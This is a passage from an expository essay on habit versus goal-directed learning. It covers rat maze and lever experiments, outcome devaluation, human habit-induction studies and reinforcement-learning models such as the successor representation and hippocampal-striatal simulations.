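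Lidocaine also blocks fibres that pass through the injected area, so some of the effect may come from other regions. A rat that can't use a memory while a region is inactive may have stored the memory elsewhere and need the region only to act on it. Jacobson and colleagues in 2012 and Ferbinteanu in 2016 found that the hippocampus and the lateral striatum can each support memories usually attributed to the other, so the two regions may have different roles in different mazes.

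Packard and McGaugh changed the start box and which parts of the rat's brain were working, but not the food's value to the rat. They inferred the kind of memory from the arm the rat entered. Kosaki and colleagues treat place versus turn as one distinction and goal-directed action versus habit as another, and leave the relation between them for experiments to test. De Leonibus and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task*, combined striatal inactivation with outcome devaluation. They found that the same turn can be sensitive to the outcome's value or be a habit, depending on how much training the animal has had.

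## Experiments that change what the outcome is worth

Tolman's group added food to a maze that rats had already explored without it. This was nearly the reverse of making a rat's reward unattractive, which no one tried until much later.

### Latent learning

Blodgett's 1929 experiment had three groups of rats. One group found food every day. Another found it from the third day and improved quickly once it appeared. In the last group, errors fell sharply once the rats found food on the seventh day.

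In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment with a longer maze of fourteen units and a longer wait for food. *Tell me why* describes three groups of hungry rats. The first found food from the first day and steadily improved. The second never found any and improved little. The third first found food on the eleventh day, then soon caught up with the first group and even ran faster. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that reinforcement affects whether an animal uses what it has learned, rather than whether it learns.

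The rats without food did get something at the end, because the experimenter took them out of the maze. *Tell me why* suggests that this small reward explains why even the rats that never found food improved a little. A follower of Hull could say that it had been slowly strengthening the correct turns, and that food then made these habits more vigorous. In later versions of his theory Hull added a multiplier, K, that grows with the size of the reward. Leaving out some further terms, the equation becomes:

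E = H × D × K

Suppose H is 0.5 for a correct turn and 0.2 for a wrong one, and drive is 1. If K is 0.5 before the food appears, the two potentials differ by 0.15. If food raises K to 1, they differ by 0.3, so the rat makes fewer mistakes although its habits are no stronger. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a survey of 48 introductory textbooks, criticises the common claim that these experiments showed unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The criticism seems fair, and Tolman and Honzik also took their three groups from two separate studies, so something other than the food may have contributed to the differences. But Hull concedes a good deal to Tolman in his defence, because he accepts that food can improve a rat's running without adding to what the rat has learned.

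The experiments are also a weak test of whether the rats were running for the food, because the rats ate in the maze before they improved. On at least one run, the food could have directly reinforced the movements that had just led to it. A cleaner test would change the outcome's value without letting the animal encounter the changed outcome at the end of its run.

### Making the reward unattractive

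Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published such a test in 1981, using a lever instead of a maze. In the usual procedure, a hungry rat first learns to press the lever for food pellets. Then, while the rat has no access to the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat them until it wants no more or by giving it lithium chloride after it eats them, which makes it ill and puts it off that food. For comparison, other rats get similar treatment that leaves their liking for the pellets intact. Finally, the rats can press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces anything.

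The last step is essential. If pressing still produced pellets, the rat would taste one it now disliked and soon press less. Thorndike's law of effect predicts the same result, because discomfort after a response weakens its connection with the situation. When pressing produces nothing, the rat never experiences the disliked food as a consequence of pressing, so its S-R link should be as strong as that of a rat that still likes the pellets. In Hull's equation, H is the same for both rats, and D is the same if the experimenter has made them equally hungry, so they should press equally often. Both will gradually stop pressing because it no longer produces pellets. If the rats that dislike the pellets press less from the start, they must be combining the knowledge that pressing brings pellets with their new dislike of them.

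An S-R theorist could reply that the rat now associates the chamber with unpleasant food and is reluctant to do anything there. Adams and Dickinson tested this by giving rats two kinds of pellet in the same chamber, one earned by pressing and the other free. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned kind later pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free kind. Rats had received both kinds in the chamber, so general reluctance does not explain the difference.

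Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity can disappear with prolonged practice, which psychologists call overtraining. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Many researchers explain the change by supposing that two systems control behaviour, according to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). In this account, the goal-directed system dominates at first, while each rewarded repetition strengthens an S-R link in the habit system until the link is strong enough to take over.

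Rats become insensitive to a change in the reward's value more readily when the reward becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. In the first arrangement, pressing faster brings little extra food. Kosaki and colleagues note from an earlier experiment that rats can stay goal-directed after long training if they keep choosing between different actions with different outcomes. A habit therefore seems to need a fairly monotonous task as well as many repetitions.

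### Belief and desire

A rat may fail the devaluation test because it doesn't know that pressing brings the food, or because its knowledge or its dislike of the food no longer affects what it does. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed calling an action intentional if it meets two criteria. The belief criterion requires the behaviour to depend on the animal's belief that the action causes the outcome, and the desire criterion requires it to depend on how much the animal wants that outcome. Their definition is close to the definition of goal-directed action used here.

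Heyes and Dickinson illustrated the belief criterion with an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, who put hungry chicks in a runway where a bowl of food moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as far. Running towards the food moved it further away, and a chick could reach it only by walking away from it. The chicks persistently ran towards the food, so their approach was not based on a flexible belief about how to reach it. In an ordinary runway, the same behaviour would have succeeded every time and looked as if the chicks knew what running achieves. The result also bears on Spence's account of the cross maze, because it shows that an animal can reliably approach a cue without knowing what its approach will bring about.

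Contingency degradation is a more common way to test belief. The food stays as attractive as before, but the experimenter starts delivering it whether or not the rat presses. A rat that has learned that pressing causes food should press less once this is no longer true. A rat with a strong S-R habit might continue, since some presses are still followed by food.

This test is less clean than devaluation because food keeps arriving during the test, so the rat goes on learning. Some of the food arrives while the rat is grooming or sniffing a corner. By the law of effect, it should strengthen those activities, which then compete with pressing. S-R learning could therefore explain a decline in pressing.

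The two tests can also give different results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which damage to hippocampal structures made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but left them sensitive to devaluation. Because devaluing the food affected their pressing, these rats must have known that pressing produced it. They may have had trouble detecting that the food now also came without pressing. Failing a contingency test therefore doesn't show that an animal never believed its action produced the outcome.

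### Trying to create habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long practice turns people's actions into habits, as it seems to do in rats. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, while the three-day group kept pressing.

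De Wit and colleagues made five attempts to produce a similar effect between 2011 and 2016, the last two by repeating Tricomi's procedure.

| Experiment | How people lost the reason to respond | Amounts of practice compared | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Experimenters disconnected the source of a shock | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 74 |
| 1B | Experimenters removed an earpiece that had played an unpleasant noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 72 |
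| 2 | Instructions said that certain coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 43 |
| 3A | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | One day or three days | 64 |
| 3B | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | One session or six sessions | 51 |

More practice did not make people reliably less sensitive to the change in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, a signal warned of a shock to one wrist, and people could prevent it by pressing the pedal on the same side. Once one shock was impossible, they cut their responses to its signal by 74 per cent on average, but their responses to the other signal by only 2 per cent. These averages combine the groups with more and less practice, which did not differ significantly.

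Thirty-three trials is little practice, and the two avoidance experiments gave little statistical evidence either way. Experiment 3A is a bigger problem for the theory, because the three-day group averaged more than 8,600 key presses, compared with about 1,900 in the one-day group, and the data still favoured no practice effect by about four to one.

Pool and colleagues, and later Gera and colleagues, also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, but they drew a different conclusion. They found that most people hardly changed their responses after devaluation, however long they had trained. They suggested that a single day of training had been enough to create habits, so extra days could add little.

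Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full of crisps may want to win more for later, or may think a high score will please the experimenter. To rule this out, they had people earn gold bars and diamonds that counted towards a cash payment. Before the test, they announced a crisis and said that one of the two items would now reduce the person's money.

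Of the 107 participants, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. As in the other replications, longer training did not make people less sensitive to the change in the outcome's value. A statistical procedure sorted the participants into those who clearly adjusted to the change and those who adjusted less. The first group contained 40 of the 52 people with long training and 31 of the 55 with short training. If one day of practice had already made habits as strong as they could get, more practice should not have made people more flexible.

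People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much a person adjusted was 0.32, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed data from Pool's and Gera's groups. These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. Even so, before we call someone's persistent response a habit, we need to check that this person, and not just the average participant, has stopped wanting the outcome.

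Molinero and colleagues tried contingency degradation instead. Their participants saw a shape on a screen and could respond once a second to earn coins. The researchers described the contingency by how much a response changes the chance of a reward:

ΔP = P(reward if the person responds) − P(reward if the person does not)

During training these probabilities were 0.6 and 0, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test blocks they were 0.6 and 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Someone who responded every second of a two-minute block could expect about 72 rewards in either training or the test. Doing nothing would bring no rewards during training but about 108 in the test. A person who understood the change would therefore stop responding, but one acting from habit might keep going.

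In the first experiment, participants practised with one shape for 24 blocks over three days and with another for six blocks. The table gives the average responses per second in this experiment and two others.

| Experiment | Less practised shape, training | Less practised shape, test | More practised shape, training | More practised shape, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
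| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

Extra practice made almost no difference in any of the three. On average, participants recognised that responding now prevented rewards, but their judgements varied widely, and some may have kept responding because they misjudged the new contingency.

Some researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports an overtraining effect within a session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants from the first version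 of the task and about 30 per cent from the second, in which the effect was slightly less reliable. They have yet to show that people who seem habitual in this task also seem habitual in others.

Time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave their old, practised response when forced to answer quickly, but the correct one when they had longer to prepare. Practice had apparently created an S-R link that they could override when they had time to think. If so, a person who passes an unhurried devaluation test may still have a habit, much as a rat that repeats its turn may still remember where the food was. The failures with people are evidence against the claim that overtraining normally gives habits control of behaviour, but weaker evidence against the existence of habits.

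### Devaluing the food in a maze

In 2000, Sage and Knowlton extended devaluation experiments to mazes. According to Kosaki and colleagues, each rat learned one of two tasks in an eight-arm maze. In one task, lights marked the four arms that held food. In the other, there were no lights, and the rat first collected food from four arms and then had to choose the other four. After Sage and Knowlton devalued the food, the rats chose as accurately as before in both tasks. They ran more slowly in the task without lights, but in the task with lights they slowed down only if the devaluation came early in training.

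The unchanged accuracy is not very surprising, since the rats had little reason to change their choice. All the correct arms led to the same unwanted food, and the wrong arms offered nothing better. Speed was a better guide to whether the rats still cared about the food, and it showed that approaching a light began as a goal-directed action and became a habit. This happened even though the rats had no fixed turn to learn, since the lights marked different arms from trial to trial.

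Kosaki and colleagues then combined devaluation with the cross-maze probe. They trained 24 rats to run from one start arm to an arm with chocolate-flavoured pellets, which the rats could reach either by going to the same place or by making the same turn each time. The rats needed about 38 trials on average to learn the task. Before a probe trial from the opposite arm, each rat had an hour of free access either to the pellets or to its ordinary food. Both foods left the rat well fed, but only the pellets made it tired of pellets. Each rat had one probe after each food, on separate days and in either order, with no food in the maze.

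| Food available before the probe | Rats that went to the place | Rats that repeated the turn | Average time to reach the end of an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food (pellets keep their value) | 14 | 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Chocolate pellets (pellets lose their value) | 6 | 18 | 11.7 seconds |

Kosaki and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned both solutions and that only one of them depended on wanting the pellets. When the rats lost their appetite for the pellets, they no longer had a reason to go to the place, and the habit of turning took over. The rats are unlikely to have simply lost interest and chosen at random, because with even odds a split of at least 18 to 6 in either direction would occur only about once in 44 experiments.

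The rats may instead have been avoiding the place where they had found food they no longer wanted. With only two arms to choose from, a rat that avoided the west arm had to enter the east arm, just as it would if it repeated its turn. Kosaki and colleagues considered this unlikely because, if knowledge of the place controlled every choice, far more than 14 of the 24 rats should have gone there when they still wanted the pellets. They also expected rats that were deliberately avoiding a food to hesitate, but running times did not differ significantly.

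Their first reply shows only that not every rat relied on the place. Suppose ten rats turned from habit on both probes and the other fourteen knew where the pellets had been. If eight of those fourteen avoided the place once they were tired of the pellets, the result would be 6 and 18. The running times don't settle the question either, because they varied so much from rat to rat that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a second or two. On both readings, though, going to the place depended on what the pellets were worth, and the readings differ only on whether the rats that turned were acting from habit.

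### Rats without a hippocampus

To settle this, Kosaki and colleagues wanted rats that relied on turning alone. They destroyed the hippocampus in 12 rats, since earlier experiments had shown that such rats rely mainly on turns. They chose this over training rats on the response task because rats usually take longer to learn that task, and the extra training might itself create a habit. Another 10 rats had a sham operation that left the brain undamaged.

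The experimenters also changed the room, because normal rats in a pilot experiment under bright, even lighting had shown no sign of navigating by place, even after minimal training. They put lamps in two corners, hung a curtain beside part of the maze, and added posters and other objects. The two groups learned about equally fast, averaging 29 trials for the rats with damage and 32 for the others.

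On the probe trials, most of the rats with hippocampal damage repeated their turn, while most of the control rats went to the place. Devaluing the pellets did not change either group's choices. The control rats took significantly longer to reach the place when they were tired of the pellets, but the speed of the rats with hippocampal damage did not change significantly. The difference between the groups in how devaluation affected speed just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.053).

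The control rats are a problem for the avoidance explanation. If it were right, they should have avoided the place most strongly, because they gave the clearest sign of knowing where the pellets had been. They still went there, but more slowly. Kosaki and colleagues suggest that these rats had not yet developed a turning habit that could take over. In the first experiment many rats had such a habit, so devaluation changed which arm they chose.

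This explanation is coherent, but it came after the results, and it relies on choice in one experiment and speed in the other. An experimenter could test it by training normal rats in the second room for longer, until some of them repeat their turn on a probe. Devaluing the pellets should then increase the number that repeat the turn, as it did in the first room.

The result from the rats with hippocampal damage supports the view that turning is a habit, but the test found no effect in only 12 animals, and even a fully goal-directed rat had no reason to switch to the empty arm. The rats' speed is more informative, because a rat that knew its turn led to unwanted food could have slowed down. The damage probably didn't abolish their ability to take account of what food is worth, since rats with similar damage in earlier lever-pressing experiments still responded less for a devalued food.

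If Kosaki and colleagues are right, turning was already insensitive to the food's value after about thirty runs. But Adams's rats were still pressing a lever for the food after 100 rewards. Either turning in a maze becomes a habit unusually quickly, or, as Kosaki and colleagues argue, it is a habit by nature.

### A turn made for the sake of the food

De Leonibus and colleagues reached a different conclusion with mice in the same kind of maze, where turning became a habit only with more training. Their experiments with a nerve toxin support this conclusion. Silencing the inner part of the striatum made turning insensitive to devaluation, as long practice does, and silencing the outer part removed the effect of practice.

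The effect of devaluation also depended on where the mouse started. After substantial training, devaluation made no difference to mice that started from the usual arm, but those that started from the opposite arm were less likely to repeat their turn. Another group, trained for 915 trials over 61 days, repeated their turn from either arm, whether or not the food had been devalued.

Kosaki and colleagues object that the mice could have learned in the maze itself that the food had become unpleasant. De Leonibus's group paired the food with illness over six days, while maze training continued. The mice therefore reached the end of the maze several times and found food they were coming to dislike. By the law of effect, this would directly weaken the habit of turning. A weakened habit might still control behaviour at the familiar start but fail in the opposite arm, where everything looks different.

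This objection is serious because withholding the reward is meant to prevent exactly this problem, so the start-arm result is poor evidence that mice turn because they know what the turn will bring. The toxin's effects are harder to explain this way. If unpleasant food had simply punished the turn, it is not obvious why silencing the inner striatum should stop devaluation from affecting the turn.

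### Whether going to a place means acting for the food

*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, a 2012 review, argues that going to a place and making a turn can each be sensitive or insensitive to the value of the outcome. On this view, the amount of training and the predictability of the task determine how much the food's current value affects the rat's behavior, whichever cues it navigates by. Kosaki and colleagues hold instead that place learning is goal-directed and response learning is habitual.

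The evidence suggests that the two distinctions only tend to go together. In both of Kosaki's experiments, devaluation had some effect on the rats that used the place and no measurable effect on the rats with hippocampal damage, which mostly turned. It is therefore reasonable to expect this pattern in rats with a few dozen trials of training. But Sage and Knowlton's rats approached lights first as a goal-directed action and later as a habit, although the same cue guided them throughout. Approaching a familiar place might change in the same way.

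None of these experiments tests that possibility directly. An experimenter would have to train rats for hundreds of trials on the place task, in which no single turn reliably leads to the food, and then let them eat their fill of it. If they still went to the old place as readily and quickly as rats that wanted the food, going there would have become a habit. To show the opposite combination, an experimenter would have to devalue the food only outside the maze and find that rats with little training became slower or less willing to make a rewarded turn.

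## What computational models of learning show

A programmer can easily build one artificial learner that goes to a place from habit alone and another that makes a turn to get food. These learners show which combinations are possible and what a learner has to store for each, but they are not evidence about what rats do. The tools for building them come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards.

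### How a stored value grows

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) mathematically defines the few terms that researchers in this field use to describe every task. A state is the agent's situation at a given moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. These definitions don't specify how to describe a state or an action. At a maze junction, for example, an action could be described as "turn right" or "go west".

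In model-free learning, the agent chooses by stored values of actions. When a single action leads straight to a reward, it can update the value with this rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value, r is the reward the agent has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The prediction error, r − Q, is the difference between the reward and the stored value. With α = 0.5 and a reward of 1 on every run, each run closes half of the remaining gap between Q and 1, so Q rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

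After N rewards the value Q is 1 − (1 − α)^N, which is the same curve as Hull's equation for habit strength with a suitable choice of constant. The two quantities differ once the food stops. Hull's H depends on the number of past reinforcements, which cannot fall, while a single run without food halves Q from 0.875 to about 0.44. Q is an estimate of reward that experience can raise or lower. But Q is a single number and does not record whether the reward was pellets or water.

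In a maze with several junctions, most choices bring no food immediately. The usual solution is to replace r in the rule with the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, slightly reduced for the delay. Suppose a rat makes two choices before it reaches food, and the reduction is 10 per cent. Over the first three runs, the value of the second choice rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the value of the first choice is 0, 0.225 and 0.45. Value spreads back from the food one step at a time, so errors near the food should disappear first, as Hull expected. The rule also deals with Tolman's complaint that a past satisfaction would have to act back on earlier turns, because the first choice gains value on a later run, when it leads to a junction that has already become valuable.

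### Four learners in one maze

Model-based learning means working out what each action leads to and what that outcome is worth. In the cross maze, a model-based learner stores which action leads to pellets separately from what pellets are worth, and combines the two only when it has to choose.

Suppose four learners have each made three runs from the north arm to pellets in the west arm. Two of them store values and two predict outcomes. In each pair, the rewarded action is coded as "go west" for one learner and "turn right" for the other. All four treat the junction as the same state whichever end they come from. To allow for the effort of running, a trained learner runs only if its best action is worth more than 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is.

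The experimenter then starts each learner from the south. Before a second test, and outside the maze, the experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the learner.

| What the learner has stored | Choice from the south arm | First response after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| "Go west" is worth 0.875 | West arm, by a left turn | Still runs to the west arm |
| "Turn right" is worth 0.875 | East arm, by a right turn | Still runs to the east arm |
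| "Go west" leads to pellets, and pellets are worth 1 | West arm, by a left turn | Stays in the start arm |
| "Turn right" leads to pellets, and pellets are worth 1 | East arm, by a right turn | Stays in the start arm |

The learner in the top row passes the test that Tolman's group designed for place learning, but it has no goal in the sense of an outcome that it represents and wants. It has a number for the action "go west". Devaluation does not change this number, which is updated only after a run, according to whether the run was rewarded. Each unrewarded run halves the number, so the learner would stop after four such runs, when the number fell below 0.1.

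The learner in the bottom row turns right in order to get pellets and stops as soon as they lose their value, so its turn is goal-directed action by the definition used here. When it starts from the south, it still turns right into an empty arm because it is wrong about what turning right brings about there. This error makes its behaviour look like that of an animal that has learned only a movement.

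Kosaki and colleagues believe that rats combine the third row with the second, while De Leonibus and colleagues found signs of the fourth row in mice. The logic of learning from reward gives no reason to expect one pairing over the other, so only experiments with animals can decide between them.

### Where the description of a place comes from

The learner in the top row solves the problem that Hull's theory could not solve. It turns left from the south, although no left turn has ever brought it food, because reward strengthened "go west" on every run and it can go west from either end. It uses the same update rule as the learner that turns right, and the two differ only in how the programmer described the action. The example assumes that some part of the learner can convert "go west" into a left turn when it arrives from the south.

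A programmer can also include location in the description of the state. Foster, Morris and Dayan did this in *Hippocampal Model of Rat Spatial Abilities Using Temporal Difference Learning*, which simulates a rat swimming to a hidden platform. Each simulated place cell responded most strongly at one spot in the pool and more weakly further away. One network used these signals to learn a value for every location, and another learned which of eight directions to swim in from each location. Over about a dozen trials, value spread outwards from the platform until the simulated rat could reach it from anywhere in the pool by swimming towards higher values. Its performance closely matched that of real rats, which take near-direct paths after about ten trials.

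The simulated rat finds a place from many starting points without a map, but its stored values work for only one platform position. In another version of the task, experimenters moved the platform every day and gave real rats four trials a day. After several days, the rats swam almost directly to the new position on their second trial of the day. To reproduce this, Foster and colleagues added a network that learned coordinates for each location from the simulated rat's sense of its own movement. The simulated rat could then remember the platform's coordinates and compute a heading towards them. The researchers also had to wipe the old values whenever the platform moved, because real rats gave up on the old position much faster than the learning rule allowed.

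In *A model of hippocampally dependent navigation, using the temporal difference learning rule* (2000), the simulated rat gradually transfers control to whichever component of the model performs better. One component, the coordinate network, is closer to what Tolman meant by a map, but it would fail if there were a barrier across the pool.

Foster and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus may be necessary for place-learning tasks "without embodying a map". In their model, the hippocampus represents where the rat is, and the rest is ordinary learning from reward. This weakens the inference from brain experiments that a rat has lost a map if hippocampal damage abolishes its place learning. The rat may have lost only the location signal to which it attached values.

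An S-R theorist could welcome Foster and colleagues' model. Hull already allowed internal stimuli, and if the firing of place cells counts as one, then swimming towards a hidden platform is a set of links between stimuli and movements. A reinforcement learner can learn about places once a location is part of its state or its action. But the learning rule does not explain how the animal turns what it sees and feels into a signal that identifies a place from any direction of approach. Foster and colleagues assumed that the rat already had such signals and a stable sense of direction, and recordings from place cells make this assumption reasonable.

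### Choosing between two controllers

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan tried to explain why an animal should have two controllers, one goal-directed and one habitual, and when each should prevail.

In one model, a simulated rat presses a lever, which delivers food, and then enters a compartment called the magazine to eat it. The rat has two controllers, and both estimate the chance that an action will eventually lead to something worth having. One builds a tree of what each action leads to and searches through it, while the other stores a value for each action. Both also track how uncertain their estimates are, and for each action the rat uses the less uncertain estimate.

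Early in training, the tree controller's estimates are more certain than the stored values because it uses experience more efficiently. A single discovery about the food immediately affects its estimates for every earlier action, while the stored values update one step at a time, working back from the food. With enough practice, the stored values become equally certain and can then become more certain, because Daw and colleagues assumed that every step of search adds some computational error, whereas looking up a stored value adds none. They also assumed that the task might change at any time, so old experience gradually loses its relevance and neither controller's estimates ever become completely certain.

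These assumptions reproduce Adams's finding that rats stop responding to devaluation after long training. They also predict two exceptions. Entering the magazine is only one step from the food, so the tree controller has little searching to do and keeps control even after long practice. If the rat has two actions that earn two different foods, it gets less experience with each. This makes the stored values less reliable compared with the tree controller's estimates, so lever pressing remains goal-directed. Experiments with rats have found both exceptions, though Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence for the first is less persuasive. The second may be relevant to people, who did not reliably form habits in experiments where they usually worked for two different outcomes.

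On this account, habits are reasonable, because the animal relies on stored values when they are likely to be the more accurate guide. This puts it at a disadvantage only when the value of the outcome changes unexpectedly. The account can be tested, because it implies that frequent unexpected changes in a task should keep behaviour goal-directed. But Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern of results and did not fit the numbers closely. The late shift to habit also depends on how much error they attributed to each step of search, which nobody had measured.

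The simulation includes a lever and a magazine, but it doesn't represent places or turns. The account therefore explains why an animal might move from the lower half of the table of learners to the upper half, but not why a rat in the cross maze would switch from "go west" to "turn right".

### Stored predictions of where an action leads

Some learners fit neither half of the table. In 1993 Dayan proposed what is now called the successor representation, in which a learner stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward in each state separately. To find the value of a state, it multiplies each expected visit by the reward there and adds up the results:

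V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after s, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. Suppose a trained rat always runs from the north arm to the junction and then to the west arm, and each step of delay reduces the count by 10 per cent. From the start, M is 1 for the junction, 0.9 for the west arm and 0 for the east arm. If the pellets in the west arm are worth 1, the value of the start is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the pellets then lose their value, R for the west arm falls to 0 and so does the value of the start, without the rat having to make another run or search through possible routes.

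The same arrangement gives a simple explanation of latent learning. A rat that wanders through a maze without food can learn which places follow which. When it later finds food, one change to R alters the values throughout the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies the successor representation to latent learning experiments.

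The learner is much less flexible when the route changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test for people that separates changes in reward from changes in route. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures. A1, A2, A3 ends in a large reward, and B1, B2, B3 ends in a small one. Later they see each sequence only from the second picture onward. In one condition, the two rewards have changed places. In the other, A2 now leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3, while A3 and B3 keep their rewards. Participants then choose whether to start at A1 or B1. In both conditions, B1 is now the better start.

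| Learner | Choice after the rewards change places | Choice after the routes change places |
|---|---|---|
| Stores values only | A1 | A1 |
| Stores the successor representation | B1 | A1 |
| Works through the steps one by one | B1 | B1 |

The learner in the middle row fails when the routes change because it has stored the prediction that A1 eventually leads to A3 and has not returned to A1 to correct it. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues found in an experiment that people have similar difficulty, and called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

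That result suggests that people store long-range predictions, but they might instead work through the steps and be slower to learn that a route has changed than that a reward has. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. This learner would also do worse when the routes change, even though it stores no long-range predictions.

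Outcome devaluation changes only the reward, so an animal that passes the test may be working out the consequences of its action, or it may be using a stored prediction that would be wrong if the maze were rebuilt. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out, the ordinary model-free learning rule can produce apparently model-based choices if the programmer describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. Here too, describing states differently gives the learner an ability that seemed to need a different kind of learning.

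### Habits from repetition alone

Daw and colleagues treat a habit as a choice guided by a stored value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that a habit need not involve value. In their model, doing something in a given situation makes the learner more likely to do it there again, regardless of the outcome. In its simplest form, the update rule moves the strength of the chosen action towards 1 and the strengths of the others towards 0, without using reward. A separate goal-directed system responds to reward, and its choices supply most of the early repetitions. This model is closer to Watson's view that frequency and recency strengthen a habit than to Thorndike's law of effect.

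In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation in which one action brings a reward half the time and another never does. After 1,000 trials, the two actions swap reward probabilities. The goal-directed system soon learns that the second action is now better, but the habit still favours the first until the learner has chosen the second consistently for some time. The model also reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation, because its habits don't depend on outcomes and so don't respond to changes in them.

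Miller and colleagues also use evidence from the brain to suggest that model-free and model-based value both belong to the goal-directed system. Experimenters can separate habitual from goal-directed behaviour fairly cleanly by inactivating different brain regions. But signals of the two kinds of value tend to appear in the same regions, mostly ones that support goal-directed behaviour. Miller and colleagues use "goal-directed" more broadly than we do here, because they include learners that store only a value, which still fail the devaluation test.

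Reward and repetition usually go together, so an experiment has to vary them separately to distinguish the two accounts. Suppose an experimenter forces a rat to make thirty right turns and ten left turns, mixed together, and rewards every one. With a learning rate of 0.5, both turns reach a value above 0.99, so a rat guided by values should have almost no preference, while a rat guided by repetition should favour the right. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. That supports repetition as one source of habit in people, but it does not show that a well-trained rat's turning comes from the same source.

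Repetition can explain the turning habit in the cross maze only if the programmer specifies that the model's habit system describes actions as turns. At first the rat runs west because it wants the food. From the north this always requires a right turn, so the right turn becomes habitual and eventually prevails on the probe trial. But the rat has gone west exactly as often as it has turned right, so a repetition rule alone would strengthen "go west" and "turn right" equally.

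### Simulating the cross maze

*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) simulates a rat's brain with two parts that describe the room differently. One part, representing the hippocampus, learns a successor representation over locations in the room. The other, representing the outer striatum, learns values for movements relative to the rat's own body, using landmarks at particular distances to its left, right, front or back. The simulated rat combines the two sets of values, giving more weight to the part that has been more reliable, meaning that its recent prediction errors were smaller. A part whose errors average 0.2, on a scale where the maximum is 1, has a reliability of 0.8. The settings that convert reliability into weight came from an earlier experiment with people, so Geerts and colleagues had less room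 to adjust them to suit the rats.

At the start of the cross-maze simulation, the hippocampal part already represents which locations follow which, because the real rats had explored the maze without food. It is therefore the more reliable part, and the simulated rat goes to the place. With training, the striatal part predicts reward more accurately. Once its reliability catches up, a built-in bias towards the part that needs less computation makes the simulated rat favour the turn. When Geerts and colleagues partly switched off one part or the other, the results resembled those of Packard and McGaugh's injections. The simulated rats kept going to the place when the striatal part was weakened, and they turned more often, even early in training, when the hippocampal part was weakened.

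The model also reproduces the main results of Kosaki and colleagues. Devaluing the food removes the value that the hippocampal part assigns to going west but doesn't change the striatal values, so more of the simulated rats repeat the turn. Simulated rats with a damaged hippocampal part make the turn whether or not the food has been devalued.

A water-maze experiment by Pearce and colleagues is a more demanding test. They placed a landmark at a fixed distance and direction from a hidden platform and moved both together every four trials. Rats with hippocampal damage did better than intact rats on the first trial after a move, because intact rats lingered where the platform had been. But the damaged rats improved little over the next three trials. The simulated rats show both effects, and the intact ones also linger. Damage that improves performance is hard to explain as a general loss of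 ability, so this result supports the idea that two ways of finding the platform compete.

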